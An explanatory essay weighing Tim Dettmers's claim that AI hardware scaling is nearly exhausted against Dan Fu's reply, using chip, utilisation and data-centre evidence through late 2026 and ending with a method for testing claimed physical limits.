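Computing kept growing after the clocks of ordinary processors stopped getting faster, because manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip. In 2013 the Einstein@Home team wrote that graphics processors had 500 or more cores, and it expected them to keep pace with Moore's law for another decade. NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, has 16,896 cores. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 4,000 products and found that graphics processors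 were still gaining speed from higher clock frequencies, larger chips and higher power limits. Their clock frequencies had started lower than those of ordinary processors, so they had more room to rise before reaching the same limit.

Computer memory also reached a limit around 2010. Ordinary memory (DRAM) stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, which needs a certain surface area to hold enough charge. As the space for each bit shrank, manufacturers had to make the capacitors taller and thinner, and capacity per dollar grew more slowly than before. Arithmetic continued to get cheaper, so memory became a larger constraint on compute growth.

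### Dettmers's case that hardware has run out

Memory is central to the best-known recent claim that AI hardware is near its limits. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made that claim in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can. Dettmers is known for methods that store AI models in fewer bits.

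The essay starts from the difficulty of moving data. A computer has to bring numbers together before it can combine them, and as transistors shrink, combining becomes more efficient much faster than moving does. A chip's caches all use the same kind of memory, but the larger ones are slower because their data is farther from the processor. Dettmers argues that a chip with 10^19 FLOP/s would be easy to build but useless, since no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

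He writes that the time and energy needed to move data grow with the square of distance. This is true of the delay along a plain wire, because its resistance and capacitance both grow with its length. But designers insert repeaters in long wires, which make the delay proportional to distance, and the energy is also proportional to distance. Distance is therefore a real problem, but a smaller one than he claims.

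Dettmers claims that graphics processors reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains, in his account, came from features that manufacturers can add only once:

- arithmetic on 16-bit numbers
- Tensor Cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices
- high-bandwidth memory
- a unit that moves data in the background
- arithmetic on 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers.

He expects that improvements to whole racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

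The last step in Dettmers's argument is that further improvements in AI will soon cost too much. In Dettmers's view, each equal improvement takes a multiple of the previous computing power. If the multiple is ten, developers could pay about the same each time as long as hardware also became ten times cheaper between improvements. If hardware stops getting cheaper, a developer that has spent $1 billion must spend $10 billion on the next improvement, $100 billion on the one after that and $1 trillion on the third. Dettmers concluded that one or perhaps two years of scaling remained.

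Dettmers had made a similar forecast around 2020, when he was a PhD student. Writing on the forum LessWrong as tim_dettmers, he expected chips to hit five limits "within a couple of years": the size of atoms, heat per unit of area, printing errors, the speed of light and the slowness of large memories. He thought capability could realistically grow by another two orders of magnitude, and that better-scaling designs such as mixture-of-experts models might add one or two more.

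The comment does not define capability, but the limits it describes clearly did not stop growth within a couple of years. NVIDIA's A100, its leading chip of 2020, performed 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Rubin performs 12 times as many, or 112 times as many with 4-bit numbers. Grok 4's training run used roughly 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's in 2020. That is more than the two orders of magnitude he thought realistic, though within the three or four he allowed for better-scaling designs. The limits exist, but none restricts how many chips a company can buy.

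### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, answered Dettmers within days. Fu leads the company's work on kernels, the programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. His employer sells AI computing, so it has an interest in the outcome. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case:

- Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of their chips' peak rate, and finished models often use less than 10% when they answer requests.
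- Developers trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, so the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 new chips had yet to appear.

Utilisation can rise at most fivefold from 20%, which is less than two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. According to SemiAnalysis, Google reached 46.2% when it trained its PaLM model, and matching that would be a 2.3-fold gain. Fu also expects developers to train with 4-bit numbers, which Rubin processes twice as fast as 8-bit ones. Together AI says that better design of software and hardware could bring the next tenfold gain. For training, higher utilisation and 4-bit numbers would provide all of that gain only if utilisation reached 100%.

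Dettmers's argument also predicts low utilisation. An H100 can perform about 590 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. To generate a token, the chip fetches each of the model's parameters and typically uses it in two operations per conversation. A chip that serves ten conversations at once therefore performs 20 operations per byte and reaches 3.4% of its peak. It would need about 300 conversations to reach its peak. Better software can help by grouping requests and storing parameters in fewer bits, but it cannot make the memory faster.

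SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that 31 groups of software changes raised the output of a DeepSeek model on AMD chips 110-fold in 26 days, from a starting point of 20 tokens a second per chip. If only utilisation had changed, it must have started below 1%. Most of the gain therefore came from fixing a very poor first version, and software that already works well cannot improve as much. Some of the gain also came from a switch to 4-bit parameters.

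Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, also thinks the largest gains come from designing models, software and chips together. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast page from the investor Sequoia Capital, he describes how several twofold gains can multiply to a hundredfold. Reaching a hundredfold takes nearly seven twofold gains that don't overlap.

### The hardware evidence through late 2026

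The claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 does not fit the data. NVIDIA's leading AI chip that year, the V100, already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory, so most of Dettmers's single-use features cannot explain the H100's gains over it. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 is eight times as fast as the V100 and does 3.4 times as much work per joule. If a V100 cost roughly $10,000 and an H100 $30,000, performance per dollar rose about 2.6-fold.

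The performance per dollar of AI chips seems to have kept rising. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an August 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that it has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate it rises tenfold in just under six years. Part of this increase may come from using numbers with fewer bits, which Dettmers would count as a gain that cannot be repeated.

Other evidence favours him. The number of 16-bit operations per joule rose only 1.23-fold between the H100 and Rubin. Heffernan attributes the growth in chip performance mainly to Tensor Cores, number formats with fewer bits and specialised designs rather than denser transistors. Anderson (2026), in *The Reticle Limit*, calculates that the hardware improved by 47% in a generation of AI chips marketed as 30 times better. Anderson is a blogger who once measured the patterns used to print chips, so the exact figure is weak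 evidence. But the gap between marketing and measurement is easy to confirm. For example, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA planned to count each piece of silicon in a package as a separate GPU from Rubin onwards, which would have doubled the number of GPUs in a rack without changing the hardware.

Fu was right about clusters. Colossus 2 has about seven times the computing power of Colossus, the largest cluster in March 2025. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected another 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. It was less confident about 2028 because Texas had stopped issuing permits, so the main threat it saw to expansion was political.

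The one or two remaining years in Dettmers's prediction end between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast fully. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, with no sign of an imminent stop. However, Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. This may be only because companies have stopped publishing the relevant figures. It is therefore unclear whether the new clusters have led to much larger training runs or mostly serve customers and smaller experiments.

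Dettmers's own recent work supports Fu's view that software has room to improve. *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) reports that his group can run a 125-billion-parameter model on a single desktop card with 24 gigabytes of memory. If the whole model is on the card, each parameter takes up about 1.5 bits; at 16 bits, the model would need 250 gigabytes. Dettmers also reports that an AI agent improved the group's software for Apple computers without supervision. These are the group's claims about its own products, but they concern existing hardware.

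This does not contradict the essay, which allowed that models could still take up less memory at the expense of arithmetic speed.

### Claims about AGI

Showing that a hardware limit rules out AGI requires knowing how much computing AGI needs and how far better algorithms could reduce that amount. Dettmers argues that current AI designs are already close to physically optimal, but he does not calculate how close.

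His definition of AGI has also changed. Around 2020 he defined it as human-level intelligence that does not make silly mistakes, and he said that AI that merely solved problems better than people on average might arrive much sooner. In the 2025 essay, AGI must also do physical work, and he expects robots to have limited impact because data about the physical world costs too much to collect. The same AI system, running on the same chips, could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

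Recent models give evidence for both sides of this question. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. But Dettmers describes an AI system in his lab that chose a bioinformatics problem and produced four results in two hours, including faults in the data the field uses for testing. The system did not match the best existing method overall. He now thinks agents have cut some research projects from a year to weeks or days.

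He and Fu agree on much of this. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommended using AI agents widely, and Fu said that agents could already help write kernels, which he considers one of the hardest programming tasks. They disagree mainly about how much performance is left in the hardware, and the usefulness of agents does not resolve that disagreement.

### How to test a claimed limit

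A forecaster can learn most about a claimed limit by asking what it depends on. The table shows what some of the limits claimed above depend on.

| Claim | What it depends on | Ceiling or rate | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel shorter than 250 nm | Voltage, insulator and shape of the transistor | Ceiling | A different transistor |
| Clocks stay near a few gigahertz | Thermal leakage and affordable cooling | Ceiling | Sharper switches or much better cooling |
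| Quantum limit on operations per second | Energy in the computer | Ceiling | Only more energy |
| Utilisation can rise fivefold from 20% | Arithmetic | Ceiling | Nothing |
| One or two years of scaling remain | Hardware prices, spending and construction | Rate | Cheaper chips or more investment |

The limit on clock speeds is partly physical and partly economic. Such a limit can last for decades even though it isn't a law of nature. Enthusiasts have run processors at more than 8 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen, but cooling a data centre that way would be uneconomic.

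The claim about scaling needs different evidence from the others, because measurements of transistors cannot show that investment will stop in 2027. Chip orders and the number of data centres under construction are much better guides.

A limit that depends on a design can hold for a decade or more after someone has shown how to avoid it, so forecasters also need to estimate how long a new design would take to reach the market. Researchers at Berkeley demonstrated fin-shaped transistors in the late 1990s, and Intel began selling chips with them in 2012. EUV lithography took more than thirty years.

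A reader commenting on *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) pointed out that Dettmers had ignored analogue devices such as memristors, which can store a number and compute with it in the same place. These devices would avoid much of the data movement that his argument depends on, and their supporters expect them to be orders of magnitude more efficient. No leading AI model runs on them yet, so a forecast for 2028 can safely leave them out, but a forecast for 2045 has to account for them.
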